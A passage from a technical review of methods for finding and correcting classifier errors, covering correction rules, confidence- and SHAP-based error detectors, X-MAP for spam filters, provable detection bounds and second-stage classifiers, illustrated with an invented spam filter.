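For Bank Marketing, they left out the length of the sales call, which nobody knows until the outcome is settled. One rule that Daly's simulated user relied on for a bank marketing dataset predicted "no" if the previous campaign had not succeeded and the call lasted at most 368 seconds. A rule like this can be accurate and readable but useless for deciding whom to call.

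The tree had the highest accuracy on Adult but also the lowest recall. On the fetal recordings, it was the only method that clearly improved F1. On the skin lesions, it changed about 15% of predictions, compared with over 25% for the alternatives. One of its rules moved hard-to-diagnose lesions with a high checklist score towards "mole" if they were palpable and towards "melanoma" otherwise. The base classifier had no direct information about whether a lesion was palpable, so no attribution of its output could have pointed to that feature.

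On Adult and the skin lesions, the tree mainly changed predictions with low or middling scores. Suzuki and colleagues attribute this to the penalty. Another likely reason is that a leaf adds the same correction to every input it contains. Lowering the log-odds by 2 flips a message with a score of 0.80, but one with a score of 0.95 stays classified as spam. This protects correct outputs with high scores but leaves most confident errors uncorrected.

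### Mining a large set of rules

A tree assigns each input to one leaf and so finds only a few separate rules. Suzuki, Iwashita and colleagues (2023), in *Rule Mining for Correcting Classification Models*, wanted a complete list. Each of their rules has the form X → δ, where X is a set of conditions, such as "age under 30", and δ is an amount to add to the score. They judge a rule by two numbers:

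- *Support* is the number of errors the rule corrects, divided by all errors of that kind.
- *Confidence* is the number of errors it corrects, divided by all the labels it changes.

Suppose 60 of the invented filter's 100 errors are genuine messages marked as spam, and the other 40 are missed spam. A rule that flips the whole group of 30 corrects 24 errors and makes 6 correct outputs wrong, so its support is 24/60 = 0.40 and its confidence is 0.80. Adding the listed domain to the rule lowers the support to 20/60 = 0.33 and raises the confidence to 1.

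The algorithm, called CRMiner, works like this:

1. Find every combination of up to five conditions that covers at least 5% of the errors of one kind.
2. For each combination, choose the δ that gives the highest confidence while keeping support at 0.05 or more.
3. Keep the rule if its confidence is at least 0.9. In the invented example, only the rule with the domain would pass.
4. Check the remaining rules on a fifth of the data that the search did not use, and discard those with a confidence below 0.7.

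The number of combinations can be enormous, but the search can skip many of them. Adding a condition that excludes no errors can only exclude correct predictions, so it cannot lower confidence. When several combinations cover the same errors, the algorithm therefore checks the longest one first. If its confidence is below the threshold, all the shorter ones are below it too.

The researchers corrected four types of classifier on four datasets of 10,000 to 45,222 examples. In almost all cases, CRMiner found over 100 times as many rules as the Local Correction Tree and two other methods. The researchers applied all of CRMiner's rules together and averaged the corrections when several rules matched.

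When the base classifier had only 100 training examples, CRMiner tended to improve predictions more than the tree. When the researchers instead shifted the class balance in ten regions of the data, the tree tended to do better. They suggest that a few separate rules may suit such clear local faults better than many overlapping ones, but they had not optimised the choice of rules.

CRMiner's full list described the ten altered regions better than the tree's rules did. But ten representative rules for each direction of correction were not enough. Beating the tree in almost all cases took 50 for each direction, or up to 100 in total, which is a lot for an engineer to check.

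### Detecting an error before relabelling it

With more than two classes, a wrong label can have several possible replacements. *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (Xi, Scaria and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses one set of rules to detect errors and another to assign new labels. The classifiers use a sequence of GPS positions to predict whether someone is walking, cycling, driving, or taking a bus or train. A detection rule changes a label to "unknown" if the classifier predicted a certain class and at least one of several conditions holds. A correction rule may then assign a new class.

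The conditions come from extra classifiers, one per class, that each predict only whether a trajectory belongs to that class, and from a check of whether the speed exceeds the maximum in the training data. The algorithm builds a detection rule by repeatedly adding the condition that catches the most errors, as long as recall for the class falls by no more than a chosen limit.

The effect of a detection rule follows from four numbers. P and R are the classifier's precision and recall for the class, s is the share of its predictions of that class that the rule matches, and c is the share of matched predictions that are wrong. Then

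precision rises by s/(1 − s) × (c − (1 − P))

recall falls by (1 − c) · s · R/P

Precision therefore improves exactly when c > 1 − P, that is, when errors are more common among the matched predictions than among all predictions of the class. Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025) proved this in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* without assuming that the conditions are independent of the errors. Recall cannot rise, because the rule only withdraws labels.

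Suppose the invented filter marks 600 of the 2,000 messages as spam, and 540 of them are spam. Its precision is 0.90. It misses 40 spam messages, so its recall is 540/580 = 0.931. A rule then removes the spam label from the group of 30, which is 5% of the marked messages (s = 0.05). Of those 30, 24 are not spam (c = 0.80). Precision rises by 0.037 to 0.937, and recall falls by 0.010 to 0.921.

A correction rule has to meet a stricter test. It raises the precision of the new class only if the share of relabelled inputs that belong there is higher than that class's existing precision. The filter's "genuine" label is right for 1,360 of 1,400 messages, or 97.1%. Relabelling the group of 30 as genuine is right only 80% of the time, so precision for "genuine" falls to 96.8%, although its recall rises from 95.8% to 97.5% and overall accuracy also improves. (Xi and colleagues state that precision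 and recall both rise if and only if the rule's confidence rises. That isn't true in general. Adding a condition that is right 60% of the time to a rule that is right 90% of the time lowers the confidence but can still raise recall.)

Shakarian and colleagues explain why detection often works better than correction. If a classifier can't tell a group of inputs apart, it has usually already given them the most common class in the group. That label may be wrong more often than usual, but giving the whole group any other label would cause even more errors.

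The results on GPS data fit this explanation. The three networks are a convolutional network (CNN), a version with a recurrent layer (LRCN), and one that also has an attention layer (LRCNa):

| Network | Flagged outputs that were wrong | Errors flagged | Accuracy without rules | Accuracy with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCNa | 99.9% | 94.1% | 0.751 | 0.763 |
| LRCN | 99.6% | 78.0% | 0.747 | 0.760 |
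| CNN | 98.7% | 98.2% | 0.755 | 0.755 |

If the detection figures held for the test data, referring the CNN's flagged outputs to a person would leave the remaining outputs about 99% accurate. Relabelling the flagged outputs brought no improvement.

The researchers then removed walking and driving from the networks' training data to simulate unfamiliar kinds of movement. Rules learned from the same reduced data improved accuracy by 6.41% for LRCNa, 8.51% for LRCN and 7.76% for the CNN. These rules could not assign the missing labels, so the gain came from detecting errors, and its size depends on how "unknown" answers are scored. When the rules could also learn from 20% of the examples of the missing classes, accuracy reached 0.65 for all three networks, an improvement of 17–18%, without any change to the networks.

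The version that Xi and colleagues published in November 2025 reports the same figures, so it adds no new experimental evidence.

### Whether good rules need attributions

None of the four methods uses feature attributions:

| Method | What it searches or edits | Source of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Daly's layer | rules that imitate the classifier | user's edits |
| Local Correction Tree | features | labelled new data |
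| CRMiner | features | labelled errors and correct outputs |
| Detection and correction rules | other classifiers' outputs, speed | labelled errors and correct outputs |

Daly's layer uses explanations in the form of if-then rules rather than numbers for each feature. Later work on detection rules has not used attributions either. *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* (2024) describes the rules' conditions as coming from domain knowledge or from other models for the same task.

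People can also find useful rules without attributions. *Why Big Data Industrial Systems Need Rules* (Suganthan G.C., Sun and colleagues, 2015) describes a Walmart system that sorted millions of products into over 5,000 types. It had to be right at least 92% of the time, which machine learning alone did not achieve. Analysts with little or no training in computer science looked for patterns in the errors and wrote rules to fix them, while developers worked on the underlying causes when they had time.

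Engineers therefore don't need attributions to find good rules, but they need to know which outputs are wrong. Attributions may still improve the search. In the comparison by Arslan and colleagues, rules built on SHAP values usually concentrated false positives better than rules built on raw features, but the study didn't measure whether acting on the rules improved the outputs. None of the four methods here was compared with a version that used attributions.

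The Heloc dataset of credit applications that Arslan and colleagues used is the same FICO data on which Suzuki and colleagues tested CRMiner. When the researchers used rules to choose extra training examples for this dataset, methods that chose more randomly gave better results. The researchers suspect that errors occurred throughout the data, which may also be why Arslan and colleagues' rules for false positives had low average lifts on it, even with SHAP values.

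### Rules that are too narrow, too broad or in conflict

A rule can make no errors on the few messages it covers and still have too little evidence to justify using it. The invented domain rule covers 20 messages, none of them frauds. With the earlier costs of 5 for a missed phishing message and 0.2 for a check by a person, labelling these messages as genuine beats referral only if fewer than 4% are frauds. With no frauds in 20 messages, the true share could still be as high as 14% (a one-sided 95% limit). The engineers would need about 74 messages without a fraud to bring that limit below 4%, and more if they had tried many rules and kept the best. Until then, they should refer these messages too.

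Broad rules tend to break correct outputs, especially if engineers copy the condition from an explanation of a single error. PyXAI, a software library for explaining models, can use a *sufficient reason* as the condition of a correcting rule. This is a set of facts about the input that guarantees the classifier's output whatever the other features are. (PyXAI changes the model itself to fit the rule, and supports this only for decision trees and random forests with two classes.)

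For the invented bank notice, the word "verify" alone is a sufficient reason for the spam label. Even if a message has no link and comes from a known sender, the log-odds are −1 + 3 − 1 = 1, so the filter marks every message containing "verify" as spam. If 400 messages in the development set contain the word, a rule that labels them all as genuine would correct at most 60 errors and make at least 340 correct outputs wrong.

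Rules that work well separately can also interfere with one another. Suppose a legitimate message has a score of 0.9 on CRMiner's scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores mean spam. A rule that subtracts 1.0 would correct the error. If a second rule that subtracts 0.2 also matches, the average correction is 0.6, so the score falls only to 0.3 and the message is still classified as spam. Using only the first matching rule in an ordered list avoids this, but then the result depends on the order. Daly and colleagues assumed that their rules never conflicted.

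Adding detection rules can also cause more false alarms. *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (2025) used such rules to decide when a stronger language model, GPT-4o, should redo a weaker model's answers to maths problems. With one group of rules, based on complexity, 76.1% of flagged answers were wrong and the system sent 19.8% of all answers to GPT-4o. With all three groups, only 48.8% of flagged answers were wrong and the system sent 38.3% of all answers. Nearly doubling the number of second attempts raised final accuracy from 86.0% to 87.7%.

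Engineers can't judge a set of rules by testing each one separately. Aparício and colleagues point out that a low-priority rule may do well only because other rules handle the cases it would get wrong. Switching off a high-priority rule can also let lower-priority rules take effect. Fraudsters also change their methods, so a rule that once caught fraud may later stop only legitimate payments.

Their system replays past transactions with different sets of rules and priorities, and measures the final decisions. It searches for a better set at random, by adding one rule at a time, or with a genetic algorithm that combines and alters promising sets. For one client, about half of the rules were enough to maintain the original performance, and for another, about a fifth. Aparício and colleagues also describe earlier work that used Shapley values to divide credit among rules instead of features.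 That method cut a set of 51 rules to 30 without lowering the F-score, but did not take priorities into account.

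## Predicting from explanations which outputs are wrong

A correction rule helps only with groups of errors that somebody has already described. An error detector scores every output of the base classifier by how likely it is to be wrong, and engineers can send the highest-scoring outputs to a person.

Engineers train a detector on development-set outputs labelled "right" or "wrong", as they do when learning rules for where errors occur. Its inputs can include the original features, the base classifier's score and attributions. The number of errors mostly determines what the detector can learn, and the invented spam filter's development set has only 100 errors in 2,000 messages.

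Researchers often report two measures:

- *AUROC* is the same measure as the AUC of the chest X-ray networks, here the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Ties count as half.
- The *false rejection rate at a 95% catch rate* is the share of right outputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of the wrong ones.

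Detectors score better on both measures if they recognise every kind of error. Suppose a detector flags only the 30 invented messages with "verify", a link and a known sender, and gives all other messages the same low score. It catches 24 of the 100 errors and rejects 6 of the 1,900 correct outputs, so 80% of its alarms are justified. But its AUROC is 0.62. To catch 95 errors, the engineers would have to flag most of the other messages at random, rejecting 93% of the correct outputs.

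A detector that does well on both measures can still raise mostly false alarms. If it catches 95 errors but also flags 10% of the 1,900 correct outputs, 190 of the 285 messages it flags, or two-thirds, are false alarms.

### The classifier's own confidence

The simplest detector flags outputs with low confidence and needs no training. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed it as the method for later detectors to outperform. The paper says that confidence is misleading when viewed in isolation, but ranking outputs by confidence only requires that correct predictions usually get higher scores than wrong ones.

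Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared many failure-detection methods for image classifiers and found that the baseline, the plain softmax score, was best overall. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) still cites the softmax score as the best across a wide range of datasets and network designs. Confidence is a weaker signal in some newer language models. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.81 for confidence in models that answer questions from documents.

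This baseline misses confident errors. The invented filter can produce eight combinations of features, and the group of 30 has the second-highest confidence. A detector based on confidence would flag these messages almost last.

### Adding up attributions by word type

Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, tested whether attributions improve on confidence for predicting which answers are wrong. They trained a RoBERTa model to answer questions by selecting words from a passage, using SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. They then tested the model on three other collections. SQuAD-Adv adds a misleading sentence to each passage, TriviaQA uses text from the web, and HotpotQA includes questions that require several steps of reasoning.

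The detector can't easily learn from attributions for single words, because most words are rare. Ye and Durrett therefore added them up by type:

F(v) = Σ φᵢ, summed over all words i of type v

Here φᵢ is the attribution of word i, computed with LIME or SHAP. A type can be a part of speech, a part of the input, or both, such as "proper noun in the question". If a question contains two proper nouns with attributions of 0.3 and 0.2, the value for that type is their sum, 0.5. The idea is that a model is more likely to answer a question wrongly when the names in it have low attributions.

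They trained a random forest on 500 labelled answers from each new collection and averaged the results over 20 random splits. The table shows how often the detector correctly judged an answer to be right or wrong:

| Inputs to the detector | SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| confidence only | 62.6% | 67.0% | 63.1% |
| top five scores and text lengths | 63.2% | 70.6% | 64.5% |
| the same, plus word types | 63.6% | 71.2% | 64.7% |
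| the same, plus SHAP attributions | 69.3% | 71.8% | 65.3% |
| the same, with LIME instead of SHAP | 70.3% | 72.0% | 65.7% |

The third row is the fairest comparison, because that detector uses information about which types of words are present but no attributions. Adding LIME attributions raised accuracy by 6.7 points on SQuAD-Adv, but by only 0.8 on TriviaQA and 1.0 on HotpotQA.

The large gain came on the most artificial collection, where many errors had the same cause, the misleading sentences. The base model gave exactly the right answer to 62.1% of these questions, so a detector that called every answer right would have done about as well as one based on the model's confidence. When the system answered only the quarter of questions that the detector rated most likely to be right, its F1, which measures the overlap between the given and correct answers, was 92.3 with LIME attributions,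 82.9 with word types alone and 72.4 with confidence.

The gain was also small on two tasks with two possible answers, where predicting that an answer is wrong also reveals the right one. One task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. The base model, which was trained on a different task, was right 50.5% of the time. A detector with word types reached 74.0%, and adding LIME attributions raised this to 75.0%. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the text and the model's scores.

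Ye and Durrett also trained detectors on one collection and used them on another. They measured success by the area under a curve that plots average F1 against the share of questions answered:

| Training → use | Confidence only | Scores and lengths | With LIME attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA → HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| HotpotQA → TriviaQA | 76.7 | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| SQuAD-Adv → HotpotQA | 75.7 | 75.1 | 71.4 |
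| TriviaQA → SQuAD-Adv | 70.9 | 70.5 | 69.3 |

The detector with LIME attributions transferred between the two realistic collections, scoring 2.0 and 1.0 points higher than the detector with word types alone, but less than a point higher than the simpler detector with scores and text lengths. A detector that had learned to recognise the SQuAD-Adv trap did worse than confidence on ordinary questions. Results were better when the training and test data also included familiar SQuAD questions. The detector with LIME attributions then scored highest in all nine combinations of training and test collections, 0.4 to 6.6 points above the one with word types alone.

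Engineers who can change the weights may do better by fine-tuning the base model on the 500 examples. On the same measure, fine-tuning scored higher than the LIME detector on SQuAD-Adv (92.7 against 83.9) and HotpotQA (82.5 against 78.2), but slightly lower on TriviaQA (77.6 against 78.7).

### Faster explanation methods

LIME and SHAP must run the base model on many altered copies of each text. Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) tried four faster explanation methods in *CATFOOD*, a study of extra training data. Two use attention weights, which show how strongly the network links words to one another, and two use gradients. SHAP took three to four days per experiment, while the others took one to two hours.

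These are the detectors' accuracies for the ordinary model, without the extra training data:

| Collection | Confidence only | SHAP | Range of the four cheaper methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv | 64.2% | 75.0% | 65.1–66.0% |
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 72.0% | 71.7–73.5% |
| HotpotQA | 61.1% | 63.3% | 62.4–63.1% |
| Natural Questions | 68.6% | 76.9% | 76.6–76.9% |
| NewsQA | 68.0% | 70.9% | 71.5–72.0% |
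| BioASQ | 63.3% | 69.9% | 70.4–71.7% |

SHAP was worth the computation only on SQuAD-Adv. On the other collections, all five methods gave similar results, although they calculate attributions in very different ways. This may be because much of the gain over confidence came from the word types, which all five had in common. The comparison didn't include a detector that used only word types, so it doesn't show whether this is right.

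### X-MAP: comparing a message with typical correct ones

The detectors so far learn from examples of errors. X-MAP, a method for spam and phishing filters, instead learns what the explanations of correct predictions look like and treats departures from them as suspicious. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *X-MAP*, describe these steps:

1. Train a spam filter on words, phrases and 17 structural features, such as the number of digits.
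2. Compute SHAP values for each message. Keep values that favour spam separate from those that favour a genuine message, and select the 200 most important features for each side.
3. Group these features into ten topics with non-negative matrix factorisation. This approximates the table of SHAP values as the product of two smaller tables, one linking messages to topics and the other linking topics to features. Each feature joins the topic in which it has the largest weight.
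4. Add up each message's SHAP values by topic and turn the sums into shares that add up to 1.
5. Average the topic sums over correctly caught spam and convert them into shares too, which gives a profile of caught spam. Do the same for correctly accepted genuine messages.
6. Compare each new message with the profile for its predicted class. The further it is from the profile, the more likely the prediction is to be wrong.

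The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For topic shares p and q, with r as their average, it is

JS(p, q) = ½ Σₖ pₖ log₂(pₖ/rₖ) + ½ Σₖ qₖ log₂(qₖ/rₖ)

The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two have no topics in common.

In the invented filter, each of the three features can count as a topic. Suppose the profile of caught spam comes from messages with "verify", a link and an unknown sender. Their SHAP values of +2.4, +1.2 and +0.5 give shares of 0.59, 0.29 and 0.12. For the bank notice, only "verify" and the link favour spam, so its shares are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Its divergence from the profile is 0.06, compared with 0 for typical spam. X-MAP could therefore flag the notice, but it would also flag the 6 frauds in the same group because they have the same SHAP values.

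On a collection of text messages, the average divergence for a logistic regression filter was 0.21 for correctly caught spam and 0.55 for genuine messages marked as spam. For messages that the filter marked as genuine, the average was 0.05 when the filter was right and 0.12 when it was wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight versions of X-MAP against detectors based on the filter's output score. The best version for logistic regression measured how evenly each topic's weight was spread among similar topics. On spam predictions, it reached an AUROC of 0.976 and beat the score-based detectors. When set to catch 95% of the errors, it also rejected 8.9% of the correct spam predictions. The invented filter marks 600 messages as spam, 60 of them wrongly. At the same rates, a detector would catch 57 of those errors and reject 48 correct predictions.

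X-MAP did less well with the other two types of filter. Even on spam predictions, the score-based detectors had higher AUROCs than the best version of X-MAP, with 0.973 against 0.957 for a support vector machine and 0.982 against 0.948 for naïve Bayes. On messages predicted to be genuine, they won for all three filters:

| Filter | Best X-MAP version | Score-based detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.881 | 0.937 |
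| Support vector machine | 0.803 | 0.903 |
| Naïve Bayes | 0.728 | 0.864 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that missed spam often lacks strong, coherent signs of spam, so its explanation looks much like that of a genuine message. They computed SHAP values exactly for logistic regression but estimated them from samples for the other two filters, which may also matter. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that the order of the most important features can change greatly between runs on the same model, even for predictions with scores above 0.9. Adding up values by topic should reduce this noise but may not remove it.

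The comparison favours X-MAP in one respect. The best-performing version differed between filters and between types of prediction, but engineers would have to choose one before seeing the test results. Zhang and colleagues also added messages generated by a large language model to balance the classes. These messages may have their own typical errors, and there are no separate results for the original messages.

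### Re-accepting rejected outputs

Zhang and colleagues also used X-MAP after a score-based detector. They set the first detector to catch 95% of errors, which caused it to reject many correct outputs as well. X-MAP then re-accepted rejected messages whose explanations resembled the profile for their predicted class. The table shows the version that used the original topic shares for logistic regression, and the version with the highest recovery for naïve Bayes:

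| Outcome | Logistic regression | Naïve Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs re-accepted | 903 of 957 (94%) | 3,130 of 3,204 (98%) |
| Caught errors re-accepted | 78 of 506 (15%) | 192 of 281 (68%) |
| Share of all errors still caught | 80% | 30% |

The paper reports net correct fixes (re-accepted correct outputs minus re-accepted errors) of 825 for logistic regression and 2,938 for naïve Bayes. This subtraction treats an unnecessary check and a missed error as equally costly. For the invented company, a check costs 0.2, a blocked genuine message costs 1 and a missed phishing message costs 5. Re-accepting would lower total costs for both filters if all the re-accepted errors were blocked genuine messages, but for neither if they were all missed phishing messages.

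Engineers can also reduce unnecessary checks without X-MAP by making the first detector less strict. A fairer test would set that detector to catch 80% of the logistic regression filter's errors on its own, then compare how many correct outputs it rejects with how many the system rejects with X-MAP added.

### The size and structure of an explanation

A detector can also use the size of an explanation. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for a set of pixels such that, if they stay the same, no small change to the others can alter the predicted class. The set is minimal, meaning that leaving out any one of its pixels would break this guarantee.

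For a small network that reads handwritten digits in 784-pixel images, the explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones. These averages exclude images for which no small change could alter the prediction. A large explanation means that small changes in many parts of the image could change the prediction, so size partly measures how close the prediction is to another class, which confidence often reflects too.

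Wu and colleagues trained simple detectors on size and confidence, using 500 correct and 500 wrong predictions for each task. The detectors were right 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs, compared with 50% for guessing. These accuracies don't show how much size contributed, because both detectors also used confidence.

Errors are much rarer in use. The digit network is right about 94% of the time, so 1,000 predictions contain about 62 errors. If the detector is equally accurate on right and wrong predictions, it would catch 51 of the errors and flag 169 correct predictions. Each explanation took about half a minute for this network and over four minutes for one of the traffic-sign networks.

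More detailed explanations have given better results for language models. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to find wrong steps in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model. For each step, they graphed which internal features influenced one another and the output. The detectors used statistics of this graph, such as the number of active features and how concentrated their influence was, along with the model's confidence.

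| Task | Best AUROC of other methods | AUROC with graphs | Correct steps rejected at a 95% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 0.59 | 0.76 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.92 | 37% |
| School maths problems | 0.63 | 0.70 | 80% |

The graphs added useful information, since the other methods included confidence and models trained directly on the network's internal values. But only 0.2% of the logic steps were wrong, and the detector's average precision on logic steps was below 1%, so false alarms would far outnumber the errors it caught. The signs of an error also differed between types of task, and Zhao and colleagues think the method requires too much computation for routine use.

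### Detectors with proven performance bounds

A detector that catches 95% of errors on the development set may catch fewer on new data. *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* gives a lower bound on the catch rate. Its correctors reduce the information about an input to a single number, with low values counting as suspicious. For each predicted class, engineers choose a threshold that rejects a share Δ of the n known errors. The probability that the corrector rejects a new error of that class is then at least the largest value, over all ε between 0 and 1, of

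(Δ − ε) · (1 − 2e^(−2nε²))

The formula accounts for the difference between the known errors and errors in general. With n independent samples, the probability that the observed share below any threshold differs from the true share by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

The invented filter has 60 known errors in which it marked a genuine message as spam. If the threshold rejects 95% of them, it is guaranteed to reject only 74% or more of new errors of this kind. With 1,000 known errors, the guaranteed share would be 89%. A corrector that rejects everything would also meet this bound, so the paper provides a second bound, on the share of correct outputs that the corrector accepts.

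The bounds hold whatever the distribution of the data, but they require that:

- the examples used to set the threshold are independent samples from the same distribution as the new inputs
- nobody used these examples to train the classifier or to choose the information that the corrector receives
- nobody used them to choose how the corrector reduces that information to one number.

The guarantee would therefore no longer hold if the company's mail changed. It also wouldn't cover a detector for the group of 30 if the engineers used the same development set to find the group and to set the threshold.

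The paper's own example breaks the third condition because labelled data were scarce. The classifier had to recognise five types of Roman pottery from photographs of broken pieces, and the corrector used the network's internal outputs rather than attributions. (The theorem would allow attributions too.) On test images, the corrector accepted fewer errors than the stated limit for three types and more for the other two:

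| Predicted type | Errors accepted | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 19% |
| 2 | 31% | 43% |
| 3 | 58% | 39% |
| 4 | 4% | 9% |
| 5 | 73% | 46% |

The paper attributes the two failures to small numbers, because there were only 12 errors for type 3 and 15 for type 5. Chance plausibly explains the type 3 failure. For type 5, a result this bad would occur only about 3% of the time if the true rate were at the limit, so the broken condition may have contributed.

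The classifier labeled about 42% of the test images correctly. Of the labels the corrector accepted, 69% were correct, but it accepted only 157 of 887 labels and rejected about 70% of the correct ones.

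## Replacing outputs with a second classifier

An error detector can mark an output as doubtful, but somebody still has to find the right label. A second-stage classifier replaces the base classifier's label with its own. Its inputs can be the original features, the base classifier's scores, attributions, or a combination. Several research groups have trained such classifiers on SHAP values, although there is a simple reason to doubt that attributions can help.

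### Whether attributions can add information

For a fixed classifier and a fixed explanation method, the input x completely determines the attributions φ(x). Anyone who knows x could work them out, so they add nothing about the true label y:

P(y | x, φ(x)) = P(y | x)

(Methods that estimate SHAP values from random samples also depend on the random draws, but these have nothing to do with the label.)

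Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation does not improve the decisions of an ideal decision-maker, one who knows exactly how features, predictions and true answers are related. If the features include everything that the model uses, even the model's prediction does not improve those decisions.

Attributions can also lose information. In the invented spam filter's group of 30 messages, a second classifier that sees the sender's domain could separate 20 of the notices from the frauds. A classifier that sees only the filter's SHAP values must give all 30 the same label, because the filter ignores the domain. Guo, Ustun and Hullman found a similar loss with hospital records and chest X-rays, where their ideal decision-maker gained far less from SHAP or LIME values alone than from the patients' features.

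The reply to this argument is that real classifiers are not ideal. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. In principle it contains as much information as the plain text, but any realistic reader or program will predict more from the plain text. They therefore measure information relative to a family V of models that the user is able to fit:

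I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any model in V can reach given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. The loss is −log of the probability the model gives to the true label. If V contains every possible model, I_V is ordinary mutual information, which processing X cannot increase. With a smaller family, processing X can increase I_V. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes this as making existing information more usable rather than creating any.

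A made-up example shows how SHAP values could do this. Suppose a message is spam if it is written in French or comes from France, but not both, and all four combinations are equally common. A logistic regression can't learn this rule from the two features, because no weighted sum of them separates spam from genuine mail. The features give it zero usable information. Now suppose a base classifier made of decision trees has learned the rule, and gives spam a score of 1 and genuine mail a score of 0. The average score is 0.5, and knowing only one feature leaves the expected score at 0.5. Each feature therefore gets a SHAP value of +0.25 for spam and −0.25 for genuine mail. A logistic regression trained on these values makes no mistakes, and the values give it one bit of usable information, the maximum for two equally common classes.

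But the two SHAP values add up to the base classifier's score minus 0.5. A logistic regression trained only on that score would do just as well, and so would the base classifier alone. To test whether attributions help, researchers therefore need at least to train the same kind of second classifier on the raw features. For a stricter comparison, they can also give it the base classifier's score. If the classifier trained on SHAP values still does better, the way those values divide the score among the features must be useful.

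### A neural network on SHAP values

Arslan, Lebichot and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Refined Classifications Driven by SHAP Explanations*, made the first of these comparisons. This is the group that had found SHAP values of mixed use for clustering false positives. They used nine datasets with two classes each, seven of them public and two from the bank BGL BNP Paribas. The procedure has four steps:

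1. Train a gradient boosting classifier on the raw features.
2. Compute its SHAP values for every case.
3. Train a small neural network to predict the true label from the SHAP values. For comparison, train another one on the raw features.
4. To reduce false positives, apply the neural network only to cases that the first classifier marked as positive, and let it change their labels. To reduce false negatives, apply it only to cases marked as negative.

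The table shows F1 in percent, averaged over five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation. "Raw" and "SHAP" refer to what the second classifier saw.

| Dataset | First classifier alone | Positives rechecked, raw | Positives rechecked, SHAP | Negatives rechecked, raw | Negatives rechecked, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 71.40 | 69.11 | 72.62 | 70.51 | 72.62 |
| Bank Marketing | 60.04 | 59.79 | 61.89 | 60.26 | 62.11 |
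| Credit Card Fraud | 99.19 | 95.25 | 99.91 | 94.96 | 99.89 |
| Heloc | 72.56 | 72.59 | 72.47 | 72.54 | 72.55 |
| Lending Club (loans) | 52.93 | 52.57 | 53.03 | 53.12 | 53.31 |
| Paysim (simulated payments) | 98.97 | 99.06 | 99.31 | 98.85 | 99.33 |
| ULB Fraud (simulated transactions) | 52.44 or 51.95 | 52.47 | 52.60 | 52.14 | 52.13 |
| Bank's first dataset | 87.65 | 83.48 | 87.63 | 86.10 | 87.82 |
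| Bank's second dataset | 90.38 | 78.82 | 91.61 | 77.91 | 91.62 |

The two-step system with SHAP values had the highest F1 on seven of the nine datasets for positives, and on seven for negatives. Arslan and colleagues also report the average of the two classes' accuracies. The system was best on that measure on seven datasets for negatives. For positives, they count six datasets, but their printed figures show five.

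The gains over the first classifier alone are small, with a median of 0.34 points for positives and 0.38 for negatives, and a maximum of 2.07. For comparison, relabelling the invented filter's group of 30 as genuine raises the filter's F1 from 91.5% to 92.9%, or 18 fewer errors in 2,000 messages. At a lenient threshold of 0.1, the improvement was statistically significant for negatives but not for positives.

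Some of the differences are too small to mean much. On ULB Fraud, the first classifier has an F1 of 52.44 in the results for positives and 51.95 in those for negatives, although the classifier should be the same in both. That gap is larger than any gain from SHAP values on this dataset.

The two-step system also had more chances to do well, because Arslan and colleagues tried nine decision thresholds for each classifier and reported the best result. Two classifiers gave 81 combinations of thresholds, compared with nine options for a single classifier.

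The network trained on SHAP values had a higher F1 than the one trained on raw features on eight of the nine datasets in both settings, often by several points. This supports the idea that SHAP values are easier to learn from, at least for this kind of neural network. But the network trained on raw features was a weak baseline. On six of the nine datasets, rechecking the positives with it gave worse results than skipping the second step. Gradient boosting often does better than neural networks on tabular data, and a network given the boosted model's SHAP values also gets its score, which is their sum plus a constant. The experiment didn't include a network given both the raw features and the score, so it can't show whether dividing the score among the features helped.

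*XStacking* (Garouani, Barhrhouj and Teste, 2025), a more recent method, leaves a similar gap. In ordinary stacking, a second model combines the predictions of several base models. *XStacking* gives the second model the base models' SHAP values instead. Its accuracy equalled or exceeded that of ordinary stacking on 16 of 17 classification datasets when the second model was a support vector machine, and on 14 when it was XGBoost. On the Adult dataset, accuracy rose by 2.6%.

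However, an ordinary stacking model receives only one prediction from each base model, while the new one receives a number for every feature from each base model. The gain may come just from the extra information about the input. Giving the ordinary stacking model the raw features as well would test this, but Garouani and colleagues report only the comparison with ordinary stacking.

### Explanations for the true class

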